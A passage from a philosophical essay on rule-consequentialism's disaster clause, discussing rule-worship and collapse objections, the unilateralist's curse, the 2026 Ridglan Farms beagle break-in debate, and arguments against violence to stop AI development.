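The reason matters because the verdict could change if people were different. Suppose again that the killings would save 400 lives a year, before counting deaths caused by fear of hospitals. If that fear caused 1,000 deaths a year, the ideal code would forbid the killings. If people were braver and it caused only 100, permission to kill would save 300 lives a year, and the ideal code might include it. Defenders of rights reply that the young man's claim to his own body cannot depend on how much other patients fear hospitals.

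Rule-consequentialists can answer that the surgeon should not be thinking about hospital attendance. A surgeon who has internalised the ideal code refuses to operate because the young man said no and because the idea of killing him is horrifying. The code gives the young man a right, and the surgeon would wrong him by violating it. Consequences matter only in explaining why people should have that right. This is a good account of how a decent surgeon thinks, but the critics were asking what makes the killing wrong, and the rule-consequentialist answer still depends on how useful the right is to people in general.

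Rule-consequentialists can also ask whether defenders of rights have a better explanation. Thomson could not say why her exemption existed, and she later abandoned it. Foot relied on the difference between harming and failing to help, but *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects that if such distinctions marked a deep moral difference, they would matter to victims in a way that they don't. A rule-consequentialist can explain why people would still want the distinction. For example, one reader's comment on that essay suggests that it may be easy to create a crisis and then "solve" it by sacrificing other people. But every explanation has to stop somewhere, and a defender of rights may think that "it is his body" is a better place to stop than "this rule has the best results".

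Other rule-consequentialists justify the code differently. Jenkins mentions the argument, which he associates with Derek Parfit, that the best rules are those that all rational people have most reason to accept. On this version, the surgeon does something to the young man that no such rule would allow, which is closer to the young man's own complaint. But braver patients are a difficulty for this version too, because if permission to kill really would save 300 lives a year, people who did not yet know whether they would need an organ might have good reason to accept it.

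A rule-consequentialist could agree that the killing would be permissible among such people, and say that it horrifies us because our own hospitals depend on trust. But many people still object after imagining the facts exactly as described, which is also a problem for de Lazari-Radek and Singer's similar explanation. The reply is especially awkward for Hooker, who defends his theory partly by its fit with our firmest moral convictions. Few people who are sure that the surgeon must not kill the young man think this depends on whether other patients would mind. Hooker can say that a moral code for real people only has to fit their convictions about real cases. But he also wanted to explain those convictions, and critics can reasonably doubt that he has explained this one.

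## What counts as a disaster, and whether the exception swallows the rule

Rule-consequentialists rely on the disaster clause when they approve of the driver and the hiker. The clause has to be broad enough to cover real disasters but narrow enough for the ordinary rules to keep some force. Critics have argued for more than half a century that no clause can do both.

### Rule-worship and collapse

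The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the charge of rule-worship famous. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, quotes Smart's example of a man on a desert island who promises a dying friend that the friend's fortune will go to a jockey club. After his rescue, the man decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart assumed that people recommend rules such as promise-keeping because they care about human happiness. He could not see why they should keep a promise when they know that breaking it would do more good.

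A rule-consequentialist might answer that the best rule about promises has an exception for cases like this one. But the same answer can be given for every other awkward case, as David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). If breaking a rule has the best results in one situation, it will also have the best results in any other situation that fits a complete description of the first, including how other people are behaving. So people who follow a rule with an exception for such situations will do more good than people who follow the rule without it. Adding an exception for every such case produces a rule that permits exactly what act-consequentialism permits, which is whatever has the best results.

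According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers from the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s thought that objections of this kind refuted rule-consequentialism. But Lyons's argument works only if a rule has no effects beyond those of people following it. An exception also takes time to teach, gives tempted people another excuse to break the rule, and makes everyone else feel less secure.

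Suppose a rule against theft could have any number of exceptions, starting with the most useful. The first does 16 units of good, and each one after that does half as much as the one before. Every exception also does 3 units of harm through the burden of teaching it, abuse and lost assurance. A rule with three exceptions is worth 16 + 8 + 4 − 9, or 19 units. A fourth would do 2 units of good and 3 of harm, so the ideal code includes only three. Rule-consequentialists would therefore still call some beneficial thefts wrong, and act-consequentialists would disagree.

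On this view, a general disaster clause takes little teaching for what it covers, since children learn a single idea that applies to blizzards, floods and murderers at the door. The clause would bring back the collapse into act-consequentialism only if people could use it for small improvements. Hooker accepts that it will very occasionally apply where breaking a rule does only slightly more good than keeping it, perhaps because preventing one disaster causes nearly as much harm elsewhere. Otherwise, a great deal must be at stake. If the money promised to the jockey club would keep patients alive, the man can probably give it to the hospital instead. If it would only buy slightly better beds, he has to keep his promise, which Smart would still call rule-worship.

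### The charge of incoherence

A rule-consequentialist who refuses to add the fourth exception escapes collapse but seems to contradict himself. He chose the rules because they do the most good, yet he tells people to follow them even when following them does not. Rajczi borrows an example from Robert Card, in which a judge could prevent a riot by convicting an innocent person but the code forbids it. Card (2007) notes in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* that the disaster clause does not remove this conflict. The conflict still arises whenever sparing the innocent person has very bad results that fall short of a disaster.

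Hooker replies that his critics wrongly assume he is committed to maximizing the good. His theory has one principle for choosing rules by their consequences and another for judging acts by those rules, but none requiring people always to do the most good. A person can also accept the theory without having that aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants above all to act in ways he can defend impartially, and who thinks rule-consequentialism identifies the rules that let him do so. Such a person doesn't contradict himself when he keeps a promise at some cost to the general good.

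This defence depends on how a person came to accept the theory. Someone who started from the belief that only good results matter will find it hard to explain why results stop mattering when he judges an act. Hooker avoids this difficulty because his argument starts from people's moral convictions.

Richard Arneson (2005) was among those who pressed the objection, though he called Hooker's defence of the theory "sustained and powerful". Card argued that Hooker's theory is either inconsistent or badly motivated as a form of consequentialism, because matching our intuitions does not by itself improve an act's consequences. Hooker answered him in *Rule-consequentialism and Internal Consistency* (2007). Hooker can accept Card's point about consequences, since he treats the match with our intuitions as evidence for the theory. But he then gives up the simplest argument for consequentialism, which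 is that nothing could matter more than how things turn out.

Rajczi thinks Hooker's reply defeats the usual forms of the objection, but offers another form that it does not defeat. Suppose a man would do more good by breaking a promise than by keeping it, but the ideal code requires him to keep it. If moral reasons come from the good that acts do, he has more moral reason to break the promise, so rule-consequentialism requires him to do what he has less moral reason to do. Smart had similarly asked why an act's belonging to a generally useful class should count in its favour.

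Woodard suggests that rule-consequentialists can say the man's reason for paying the jockey club is simply that he promised to. The value of the code separately explains why promises give people reasons at all. This answer avoids the contradiction and matches how a decent person thinks about promises, but it won't persuade anyone who is sure that good results are the only source of reasons. Rajczi concludes that the objection exposes drawbacks in the theory without refuting it, so people have to compare the whole theory with its rivals.

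### Making a rule and following it

Legal theorists face a similar problem, which they often call "the gap". A legislature can have good reason to issue a rule without exceptions even though a citizen sometimes has good reason to break it. Suppose a town closes a mountain road in winter because of avalanches. Each year 100 drivers think they have a good enough reason to use it anyway. Twenty of them are right, and each would do 3 units of good by driving through. The other 80 would each do 1 unit of harm. If all 100 go, they do 60 units of good and 80 of harm, a net loss of 20, so the town should want everyone to obey. Yet a driver with clear evidence that she is one of the twenty would do 3 units of good by ignoring the closure.

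Hurd (2005), in *Why You Should Be A Law-Abiding Anarchist (Except When You Shouldn't)*, argues that a person should break a law when the reasons for breaking it are stronger than the reasons for obeying it, and that the bare fact that it is a law is not itself a reason to obey. She still lists many good reasons to obey the law. Laws often reflect more experience than one person has. Others may copy a violation without understanding it, which is why parents who normally jaywalk use the crossing when their children are with them. People who rely on a rule can also suffer when somebody breaks it.

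Hurd's opponents say that rules lose their advantages if people reconsider them every time. Hurd thinks this leaves them with two unattractive options. They can argue that it is reasonable to stop using one's own judgement, or they can accept that it is sometimes right to do what one knows to be wrong. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro suggested that people can tie themselves to rules mentally, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Hurd replies that Ulysses needed real ropes because willpower was not enough. She also thinks the possibility that she might misjudge a rule on some other day is irrelevant to today's decision. When people misjudge, she wants the law to punish them, partly so that they learn why the rule was wise.

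Hurd is right that a driver who *knows* the road is safe gains nothing by obeying. But the town can't give Hurd's advice to the 20 without the other 80 hearing it, and punishing drivers after an avalanche is too late to prevent the harm. Rule-consequentialists ask what would happen if everyone learned a piece of moral advice, so they judge the matter as the town does. On their view, if the figures are right, a driver acts wrongly by going even when she correctly sees that going would do some good.

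The disaster clause allows people to break a rule to prevent a disaster. A driver may take the closed road if their passenger will die without a doctor, but not merely because doing so would do more good than harm. Rule-consequentialists therefore have to call a beneficial act wrong only when it breaks a rule without preventing a disaster.

### Eight million Londoners

To apply the clause, people need some idea of how bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster. Leonard Kahn examined this problem in *Rule consequentialism and disasters* (2013), and Woollard quotes his central case. Unless John lies to Harriet, a demon will torture 8,000,000 Londoners for a year. John should obviously lie, and the disaster clause permits it. He should also lie if the demon threatens only 7,999,999 people. Kahn keeps reducing the number by one until it is too low to count as a disaster and John faces only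 a "near disaster".

Kahn then takes up a question from Arneson. If following the ideal code is irrational and wrong when it leads to disaster, why is it not also irrational and wrong when it leads to a near-disaster?

Kahn defines a disaster in terms of the code. A situation is a disaster if and only if letting everyone break a rule to prevent it, when there is no other way, has a higher net value than not letting them. Suppose that permitting such lies does 50 units of harm by reducing trust, and that sparing one Londoner does 1 unit of good. A threat to 51 Londoners is then a disaster, but a threat to 50 is not. Kahn thinks this distinction is not arbitrary, because the ideal code gives a moral reason for it. He adds that even if the word "disaster" were vague, that would be no reason to prefer a rival theory, because every plausible ethical theory needs something like a disaster clause.

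Woollard agrees that the code should settle what counts as a disaster, but she objects that Kahn's story assumes a single standard for every rule. The threshold for lying is low, so unless this lie is unusually terrible, John should tell it to save even one Londoner from a year of torture. Kahn could repair the example by having John cut off Harriet's finger instead of lying, since it is unclear how many Londoners he would have to save to justify that.

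Her other objection is that Kahn leaves out internalisation costs. His definition compares two totals, which suggests that one must be larger and that the boundary must be exact. People would have to learn a separate boundary for each rule and kind of situation, and to feel that torturing 51 people was morally very different from torturing 50. Woollard compares this to teaching children that pain matters less on Tuesdays. The children would want to know what was special about Tuesdays, and "the best code treats them differently" would not satisfy them. The 51st victim is one more person in agony, but so is the 50th, and nobody could explain why only the 51st changes what John may do.

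Exact limits are sometimes worth having even though they look arbitrary. Woollard gives the example of the 70 mph speed limit on British motorways, where a definite number helps drivers avoid dangerous speeds and makes penalties fairer. Hardly anyone faces demons, so an exact number of Londoners would bring no such benefit. She therefore expects the ideal code to leave some cases in which cutting off the finger is neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden. People might respond with regret, but without blame, to someone who did it in such a case. Woollard is unsure whether a rule-consequentialist may appeal to what people find morally arbitrary when calculating the burden of teaching a rule, since that calculation is supposed to produce the moral judgements. But she could argue instead that long lists of exact numbers are hard to learn.

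Woollard's account of the boundary is more believable than Kahn's, but a blurred boundary doesn't answer Arneson's question of why a person should keep a rule at all when the result will be nearly as bad as a disaster. Rule-consequentialists have to reply that a looser disaster clause would do more harm overall. Suppose that a certain kind of lie does 1 unit of harm, so that telling it does good on balance whenever it prevents more than 1 unit. Suppose also that people would misuse a permission to tell such lies so often that the best rule allows them only when they prevent at least about 10 units. Someone who could prevent 5 units of harm must then tell the truth, although lying would have done 4 units of good on balance.

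If people would rarely misuse a looser clause, the limit falls towards 1 and rule-consequentialism begins to resemble act-consequentialism. The more they would misuse it, the higher the limit and the worse the near-disasters people have to put up with. The old dilemma between collapse and rule-worship therefore remains in a milder form, as a trade-off that depends on how people would use the clause. This trade-off doesn't affect the driver or the hiker, because a human life is far above any sensible limit for traffic offences and broken windows.

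### Conflicting rules

In Woodard's account of the birthday cases, the disaster clause adds no new reason and only marks where the ordinary reason to prevent harm outweighs the promise. He argues that if a different kind of reason began to apply there, we would have to explain why it began exactly when breaking the promise became right.

This again seems to collapse rule-consequentialism into act-consequentialism, which also recognises a general reason to prevent harm. Woodard replies that the theories would coincide only if that reason outweighed all others in every case. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have a duty to do good for others, alongside separate duties such as keeping promises, and no one considers him an act-consequentialist. Woodard also thinks rule-consequentialism has an advantage over other theories that allow constraints to be overridden. It can explain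 why preventing harm sometimes comes first, because a code with an overriding rule about disasters does more good than a code without one.

The disaster clause does not help when two rules conflict and no disaster threatens. *Conflicts of Rules in Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* (Eggleston, 2007) describes a man called Mike, who could act against corruption or protect a child in his family whose expensive private treatment depends on his ignoring the corruption. The child's condition is not life-threatening, and Eggleston asks readers to adjust the details until the two options have comparable results. Hooker says that people must use judgement to resolve such conflicts, and that the theory shares some of the indeterminacy of ordinary morality. Eggleston argues that this does not solve the problem.

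Rule-consequentialism needs to explain what Mike should base his judgement on when rules conflict. If he should simply look for the better outcome, the theory gives way to the case-by-case view whenever rules conflict, which is often. If he should look for something else, the theory needs to say what makes his choice right. Woodard's discussion of a virtuous person suggests a partial answer. Someone who has internalised the ideal code is averse to breaking promises and to letting people come to harm, and the strength of each aversion varies from case to case. The code fixes these strengths as well as the rules, because teachers can bring children up to mind some things more than others. Mike should do whatever a person with the best set of aversions would do. This will settle most conflicts, but in close cases such a person may be as torn as anyone else.

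### A small chance of preventing extinction

The disaster clause also requires people to make sacrifices for others, but only up to Hooker's lifetime limit, because he thinks teaching people to give endlessly would be too burdensome. Woollard repeats an objection from the philosopher Robert Noggle. In his example, Alice has already given as much as the limit requires when she comes across a child drowning in a shallow pond, and the limit seems to let her walk past to keep her clothes clean. Woollard answers that what counts as a disaster should vary here too. People owe more in a rare crisis that involves them personally than they owe to causes that need money every year.

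Hooker thought morality could require extreme self-sacrifice, beyond his usual limit, if nothing else would save something like a significant proportion of humanity. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) argues that the usual limit does not hold for reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction. If at least 10 million billion people could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would add 100 billion lives to the expected total.

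People who see no moral reason to bring happy people into existence will reject this calculation, but the numbers are large even without future people. About 8 billion people are alive now, and 1 in 100,000 of them is 80,000.

The article argues that removing lasting harms such as hunger also makes humanity better able to survive, so people's lives should improve as they reduce existential risk. It does not conclude that everyone must live in poverty for the sake of the future. Individuals would learn only a general rule about reducing existential risk, and institutions would do the complicated calculations.

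That argument is about sacrifice, not about breaking the law. The clause permits breaking the law only when nothing else will prevent the disaster, and anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction very slightly can usually do so lawfully, such as by giving money or doing research. But somebody might have no lawful way. The clause can't require certainty, because the driver doesn't know that his passenger will die, and an even chance of her death would surely be enough. If people should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, then a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone alive is worth as much as saving 80,000 people for certain. Almost any crime could then qualify if the criminal could connect it to the survival of humanity, and the exception would swallow the rule.

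A rule-consequentialist can reply by considering everyone who would use such a permission. Suppose that 1,000 people would commit a serious crime because each of them thought it would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Ten of them are right, and together they reduce the risk by about 1 in 10,000. The other 990 are wrong, and each raises the risk by an average of one in a million, perhaps by exposing a dangerous secret or discrediting people who were doing useful work. Together they raise it by about 1 in 1,000, roughly ten times the reduction. The enormous stakes therefore count against the permission in this case, because they also make the mistakes more harmful.

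Such mistakes are easy to make. Even ending hunger might have a hidden danger if it speeds up development, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves suggested could bring dangerous technologies sooner. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* rejects this worry but concedes that people know very little about how particular efforts will affect the distant future.

The reply fails if the 990 do only ordinary damage. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 is worth 800,000 present lives, so the ideal code might have to permit a great deal of crime. Rule-consequentialists could say that nobody can recognise chances this small or teach others to do so. They could also stop multiplying value by probability when the probability is tiny, though that would change how Hooker calculates expected value. A clause limited to evident dangers and acts likely to work would be far easier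 to learn. It would allow a technician to break into a locked control room to stop an accidental missile launch, but it would not cover a burglary justified only by a theory about its effects over the next thousand years.

Woollard mentions the opposite danger. Perhaps people cannot learn to care about those who will live in the far future, or could learn to only through very great sacrifice. The ideal code might then give future people little weight, and following it could be catastrophic for them. To prevent this, a rule-consequentialist would need an "escape clause" outside the code, and he could not define a disaster as whatever the code treats as one, because the code would have overlooked this one. Adding the clause would mean he no longer judges every act by the ideal code, but without it Smart's complaint about rule-worship applies to the code as a whole.

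## Who may judge that there is an emergency

A person in an emergency usually has to decide alone whether the disaster clause applies. The hiker can't ask a judge about the storm, and the driver has no time to argue with the police. So in practice, a code that lets people break the law in an emergency lets them break it when they *believe* there is one. Some of them will be wrong, and the ideal code has to take their mistakes into account.

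### False alarms

Moore showed that someone with fairly good judgement can still be wrong most of the times he thinks he has found an exception. A rule-consequentialist needs to know how often people using the permission would be wrong, and how much harm each mistake would do.

Suppose 100,000 people in a country wonder each year whether a danger entitles them to break into a building, and the danger is real for only 100 of them. If people recognise 95 per cent of the real emergencies and mistake 2 per cent of the other situations for emergencies, there will be 95 justified break-ins and 1,998 mistaken ones. Fewer than one in twenty of the break-ins will be justified.

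This looks like a strong case against the permission until we ask what the mistakes cost. If each justified break-in saves a life and each mistaken one does £500 of damage, the country saves 95 lives for about £1 million, which is a bargain. Now suppose the permission is to kill an innocent person in an emergency, and people make errors at the same rates. They would kill 1,998 people by mistake. If B is the good that each justified act does and C is the harm that each mistaken act does, the permission is worth having only if

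95 × B > 1,998 × C,

which means that B must be more than about 21 times C. Saving a life is easily worth 21 broken windows, but saving five lives is not worth 21 killings.

A stricter test would reduce mistakes. If the code allowed break-ins only when anyone could see the danger, as with smoke or deep snow, false alarms might fall from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, or about 100 a year. But people might also miss more of the real emergencies and act in only 80 of them. The stricter test would be a bad choice for break-ins, because 15 people would die to save about 1,900 windows, but a very good one for killings. The ideal code should therefore let people act on weaker evidence when a mistake would do little harm, and require much better evidence when it would do great harm.

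### When one person is enough

Some acts do their damage if only one person in a large group decides to go ahead. Suppose each of N people has a probability p of wrongly concluding that such an act is justified, and that they decide independently. The chance that a given person refrains is 1 − p, so the chance that they all refrain is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is therefore

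1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one member makes the mistake is about 10 per cent for a group of 10, 63 per cent for a group of 100 and more than 99 per cent for a group of 500. To keep the risk for a group of 100 down to 5 per cent, each member could have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of making it. People's errors are not independent, since many people may have read the same alarming article. That makes it less likely that anyone acts wrongly, but when someone does, others will probably do the same.

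Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences or help somebody build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. He may be as well-meaning and intelligent as his colleagues. But the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable view of publishing, and that person is likely to have overestimated its benefits, just as the winner of an auction is likely to have overestimated the prize's value.

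Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They might talk to the others first, accept the view of the majority or an institution, or treat the others' inaction as evidence against acting. The curse also applies when any one member of a group can block something good.

The hiker has no colleagues to consult, but this matters less because he is the only person at the cabin. He isn't part of a larger group whose most excitable member would be the one to break in. He is also the only person who can save his life, whereas when many people could help, each can be strict about what counts as an emergency. If 100 potential rescuers would each recognise a real emergency only one time in 20, and judged independently, there would still be a 99 per cent chance that at least one acted. The curse is therefore a reason for restraint mainly when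 thousands of strangers care about the same cause and any of them could take drastic action for it.

### If everyone felt free to do it

In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), Sydney Levine and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge acts by universalisation, as Bentham judged tax evasion. Participants read about a man who starts using a powerful new fishing hook. The lake can support a few people using the hook, but the fish will die out if many do. In the main comparison, only he used it, so the fish were safe, and the researchers varied how many other people in the town *wanted* to use it.

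Participants found the man's behaviour less acceptable when many others were interested, although his action was the same in both cases and did no harm. The researchers built a mathematical model that predicted people's judgements from what would happen if everyone who was interested felt free to act. It explained the results better than models based only on the act's actual effects or on existing rules. Children showed a similar pattern.

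The results fit Sidgwick's point about celibacy and suggest that universalisation is part of ordinary moral thinking. But the experiments were about using up a shared resource, and don't show how people judge someone who breaks the law because he wrongly believes there is an emergency. A finding about how people judge also can't prove that they ought to judge that way.

People would use an exception for emergencies when they believed they had found a disaster. Very few people ever believe that a blizzard is about to kill them, but far more believe that some legal practice in their own country is a terrible and continuing wrong.

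### The Ridglan beagles

Ridglan Farms, in Blue Mounds, Wisconsin, bred beagles for medical research. Activists had accused it of cruelty for years. According to Columbia Gorge News, a judge agreed in early 2025 that there was evidence to support charges and ordered the appointment of a special prosecutor. In *Report of Special Prosecutor*, Gruenke (2025) concluded that he could charge the company with one kind of felony. Staff who were not vets had routinely removed part of dogs' swollen eye glands without general anaesthetic. He didn't think he could prove the allegations about cages, dirt and injuries. In October 2025 he agreed not to prosecute, and in return Ridglan agreed to stop breeding dogs for sale and give up its state licence by July 2026. It could still use dogs in its own research. The company has always denied mistreating its dogs.

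Activists thought this left the dogs in danger. On 15 March 2026, a group of them broke in and took 22 beagles, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *47 Animal Rights Activists Who Raided Ridglan Farms Charged With Felonies* (2026). Other reports give the number as 23 or 30. In April, about 1,000 people tried to take the rest. Police stopped them with tear gas, rubber bullets and pepper spray, according to Fischer's *A month after police used pepper spray on animal activists* (2026).

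Two animal welfare groups then bought about 1,500 of the dogs. The last ones left in August, and *Ridglan Farms beagles* (Polcyn, 2026) puts the total released since May at more than 2,100. Prosecutors charged 47 people over the March break-in. Four others, charged earlier as its leaders, face trial for burglary in January 2027. In November 2026 Judge John Hyland ruled that the four may not argue that the rescue was legally justified, according to *Dane County judge blocks 'rescue defense' in Ridglan Farms break-in trial* (The Madison Focal, 2026).

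The release of the dogs does not show that the break-in was necessary. Fischer reports that talks to buy them began months before the April attempt, and the president of one of the groups said it was unconnected to the protests. The publicity may still have made Ridglan more eager to sell, and nobody can tell what would have happened to the 22 dogs otherwise.

The break-in was partly a protest. A participant who posts online as lincolnq wrote that the group wanted to push the police to act on documented cruelty, and that altruists often lack moral courage. But participants also defended it as an emergency rescue, and one compared it to breaking the window of a locked car to save a dog on a hot day.

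Few people would object to breaking a car window to rescue a dog from the heat. The dog may die within minutes, any passer-by can see that it is suffering, nobody has yet examined the case, and the owner may well be grateful. At Ridglan the alleged harm had gone on for years, and a judge and a prosecutor had already examined the evidence. The activists were overruling an official decision that they thought was badly wrong. They had some grounds for thinking so, because the prosecutor had found evidence of a felony and still left the dogs where they were.

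### The abortion clinic

Some effective altruists supported the break-in, which led to a long argument within the movement. One critic asked readers to imagine that everyone with similar convictions did the same. Some people believe that abortion is murder, some that energy companies are destroying the natural world, and some that immigration will end Western civilisation. If each group accepted a principle that permits serious lawbreaking to stop irreparable harm, hundreds of activists might regularly smash their way into clinics, energy companies and refugee charities with sledgehammers.

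Another reader asked what the Ridglan activists would say to someone who kidnapped a doctor on the way to work at an abortion clinic and pleaded necessity. A defender replied that kidnapping is violent and that the fair comparison is breaking into the clinic to disable its equipment without hurting anyone. The defender thereby accepted most of the objection, because a principle that allows the beagle rescue but forbids kidnapping would still allow people to sabotage clinics, which most of the activists' supporters would presumably hate.

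The defender had a better argument, which is that Ridglan may have been breaking the law, whereas a clinic that performs legal abortions is not. Activists could appeal to a narrower principle, that people may step in when officials have found evidence of a serious crime and won't stop it. Opponents of abortion could not use this principle against a lawful clinic. But it gives the March break-in only limited support, because Gruenke found only one chargeable practice and wrote that Ridglan had used the substandard procedure "until recently". Activists said the mistreatment was continuing, so they would have needed good evidence of that as well.

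Other defenders denied that the tactic has to pass a universalisation test. A legal scholar called it a strategy for drawing attention to an injustice, and said most people could never join in because they have jobs. Another participant was surprised that people who think abortion is murder don't do more to destroy clinics. These are claims about how many people would act if they felt free to, which is what Levine and her colleagues varied in their experiments. If the number would always stay small, the objection is much weaker. But it may be small partly because most people think such break-ins are wrong, as Sidgwick pointed out about lying, and publicly permitting them would weaken that belief.

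The scholar also warned that slaveholders had used the same kind of argument when they said slave rebellions would destroy Southern society. This is a good reason to ask what an act would destroy if everyone did it. If every enslaved person had felt free to rebel, slavery might have ended sooner, and a code that gives everyone's interests equal weight would count that as an enormous benefit.

### Victims who cannot vote

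The critic's second argument was about democracy. People who live together but disagree deeply about morality need some way to settle the law, and a fair process gives them a reason to accept results they dislike. The critic thought lawbreaking was most clearly justified when people without political rights broke the laws that excluded them. That justification ends once they can vote, but one based on the interests of animals never ends, because animals will never vote. There is also no obvious limit to the number of voiceless groups that somebody might claim to represent.

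Wayne Hsiung, one of the four defendants, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. NC Lawyers Weekly's *Attorney who led beagle farm raid* (2026) quotes him as saying that dogs can't file a lawsuit, call 911 or make a criminal complaint. Defenders in the online debate added that the critic's rule protects those closest to having power but doesn't protect babies and animals, who can never speak for themselves. One defender asked why women may break the law to get the vote but nobody may break it to rescue babies from Josef Mengele, the Nazi doctor who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz.

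The critic answered that Nazi Germany was a dictatorship, so neither the argument from fair process nor the usual case for obeying the law applied there. The defender then turned to Willowbrook, a New York institution for disabled children where researchers in the 1960s deliberately infected children with hepatitis. The critic replied that many parents could lawfully have taken their children home but had nowhere better to send them, and that lawful campaigning eventually found the money, though far too slowly. This may be right about Willowbrook, but it avoids the question. The defender asked what the critic would say if removing the children had been illegal, and suggested universalising in another way, by imagining being the one in the institution or the cage and asking what you would want other people to do.

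That test makes people take the victim seriously, but someone who thinks a fetus is a person can use it too. It also covers only the cases where the rescuer is right.

A rule-consequentialist can accept part of each argument. When victims can't complain or vote, lawful methods are more likely to fail them, so there will be more real emergencies that only lawbreaking could end, which makes a permission to break the law more valuable. But there will also be more false alarms, because the victims can't correct a rescuer who has misunderstood their situation, and anyone can claim to speak for them. Almost everyone agrees that nobody may deliberately infect disabled children with hepatitis, as happened at Willowbrook, so a permission to rescue them would not need to rely on one faction's contested view of who counts. Such agreement might resolve the problem in some cases, but there is none about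 using beagles in research or about abortion.

Defendants sometimes hope that a jury will judge the emergency afterwards. Hsiung's lawyer said he didn't want the case dismissed, because his client should have his day in court. *Establishing (Non)Human Significance*, a law review article, says that courts often prevent defendants in animal rescue trials from showing juries evidence of cruelty. It also describes a case in which a jury acquitted activists who had taken two piglets from the meat producer Smithfield. A juror later explained that the charges required the piglets to have some value, and the jurors didn't think they had any. So even an acquittal may reveal little about whether ordinary people saw an emergency.

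### Punishment as a tax

One participant in the Ridglan debate argued that if everybody broke the law for their own cause, they would go to jail and then stop. The participant compared punishment to a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others. If a carbon tax already covers the damage from a car journey, it would be a mistake to tell the driver to pay the tax and also give up the trip for the sake of the climate. Similarly, someone willing to go to prison for a rescue has supposedly already made up for the disorder it causes.

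The critic replied with an example in which the convenience of driving instead of taking the train is worth $101 to you, and the journey's emissions do $100 of harm.

| What happens to the tax | Your gain | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no tax | +$101 | −$100 | +$1 |
| You pay $100, and the government shares it out | +$1 | $0 | +$1 |
| You pay $100, and the government wastes it | +$1 | −$100 | −$99 |

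In the last row, the government spends the money on goods and throws them down a disused mine. You still come out $1 ahead, so you drive, but the journey leaves people $99 worse off overall. The critic thought prison was like this, because the prisoner loses years of freedom and work and nobody receives what he loses. The public also has to pay for the police, the court and the cell. Chris Carraway, a lawyer with a group that defends animal activists, has complained about this expense, telling Wisconsin Public Radio that the county was spending "so much of taxpayers' money" on pursuing them.

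The defender agreed that prison wastes resources but said the benefit could be larger than $101. If the journey were worth $1,000, it would still do $800 of good after subtracting the harm and the wasted tax. The defender's example was someone who speeds because his wife is in labour. The defender is right, so comparing punishment to a tax can't settle whether a particular crime is worthwhile.

They also disagreed about whether current punishments are heavy enough. The defender thought they must be, since many people have strong moral convictions but very few destroy property for them. The critic replied that British climate activists suddenly began breaking the law in large numbers between 2018 and 2023, although the penalties had not changed. Something else must have restrained them before, probably a shared belief that such tactics were wrong. If so, telling people that they may commit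 any crime if they are willing to accept the punishment would remove a restraint that punishment does not replace.

The tax has a more basic problem. A driver knows roughly how much he values his own convenience, so a price makes him weigh that value against the harm to others. An activist's benefit goes to somebody else, and he may have imagined it. The code needs people to judge accurately, but the threat of prison selects for confidence. It will deter people whose convictions are weak, but not someone who is completely certain and wrong.

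### Violence over AI

The same problem arises on a larger scale for people who believe that superhuman AI will soon kill everyone. If they are right, it is hard to think of a worse emergency. Yudkowsky, who believes this, condemned unlawful violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* mainly because it would not work.

He explained this by comparing AI with other causes. Stopping one coal-fired power station does a little good because it leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. But shutting down 5 per cent of AI research, he argued, would not reduce deaths by 5 per cent, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. An executive who had second thoughts would be replaced, and if a company were ruined, other companies would buy the chips it had meant to use. Desperation doesn't make such acts work, just as a parent whose child has cancer can't cure it by killing puppies, however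 certain the diagnosis is.

One reader thought the comparison with puppies made the argument too easy. Whoever threw the firebomb at Sam Altman's house probably believed that Altman was helping to cause the danger and that removing him would gain time. A closer comparison would be someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer. That person has a theory about causes, and to dissuade him, someone has to show that it is wrong. Yudkowsky does answer such a theory with his points about executives and chips, but they are predictions about an industry, and a frightened person may not share them.

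His other argument was that people can predict lawful force but not a vigilante's. He accepted that all law rests on force, and the treaty he wanted would ultimately allow its members to destroy an illegal data centre with an air strike. But he thought the members should tell even North Korea in advance exactly what would happen if it built one.

Several readers disputed the claim that only states can use force predictably. One cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament justified fighting Charles I by appealing to established rules that the king was breaking. Governments can also be capricious, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge. The same reader said that we should expect people with no other recourse to defend themselves, rather than hope that they will all refrain. These are good objections, but they are much weaker as a defense of a lone attacker, who has no Parliament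 behind him and has published no rules that his victim could have followed.

Others doubted Yudkowsky's claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in states with working police. One critic cited the American revolutionaries and the Weathermen, who carried out bombings in the United States around 1970 and some of whom later got desirable university posts. He added that victorious movements tend to hide or excuse their violence, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Another reader replied that the careers of former Weathermen don't show that the group achieved its aims.

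One commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones do. The critic objected that few researchers would want to publish the opposite result. So the evidence is weaker than Yudkowsky suggested, though it still favours his view. None of the examples shows that attacking individuals could stop a worldwide industry.

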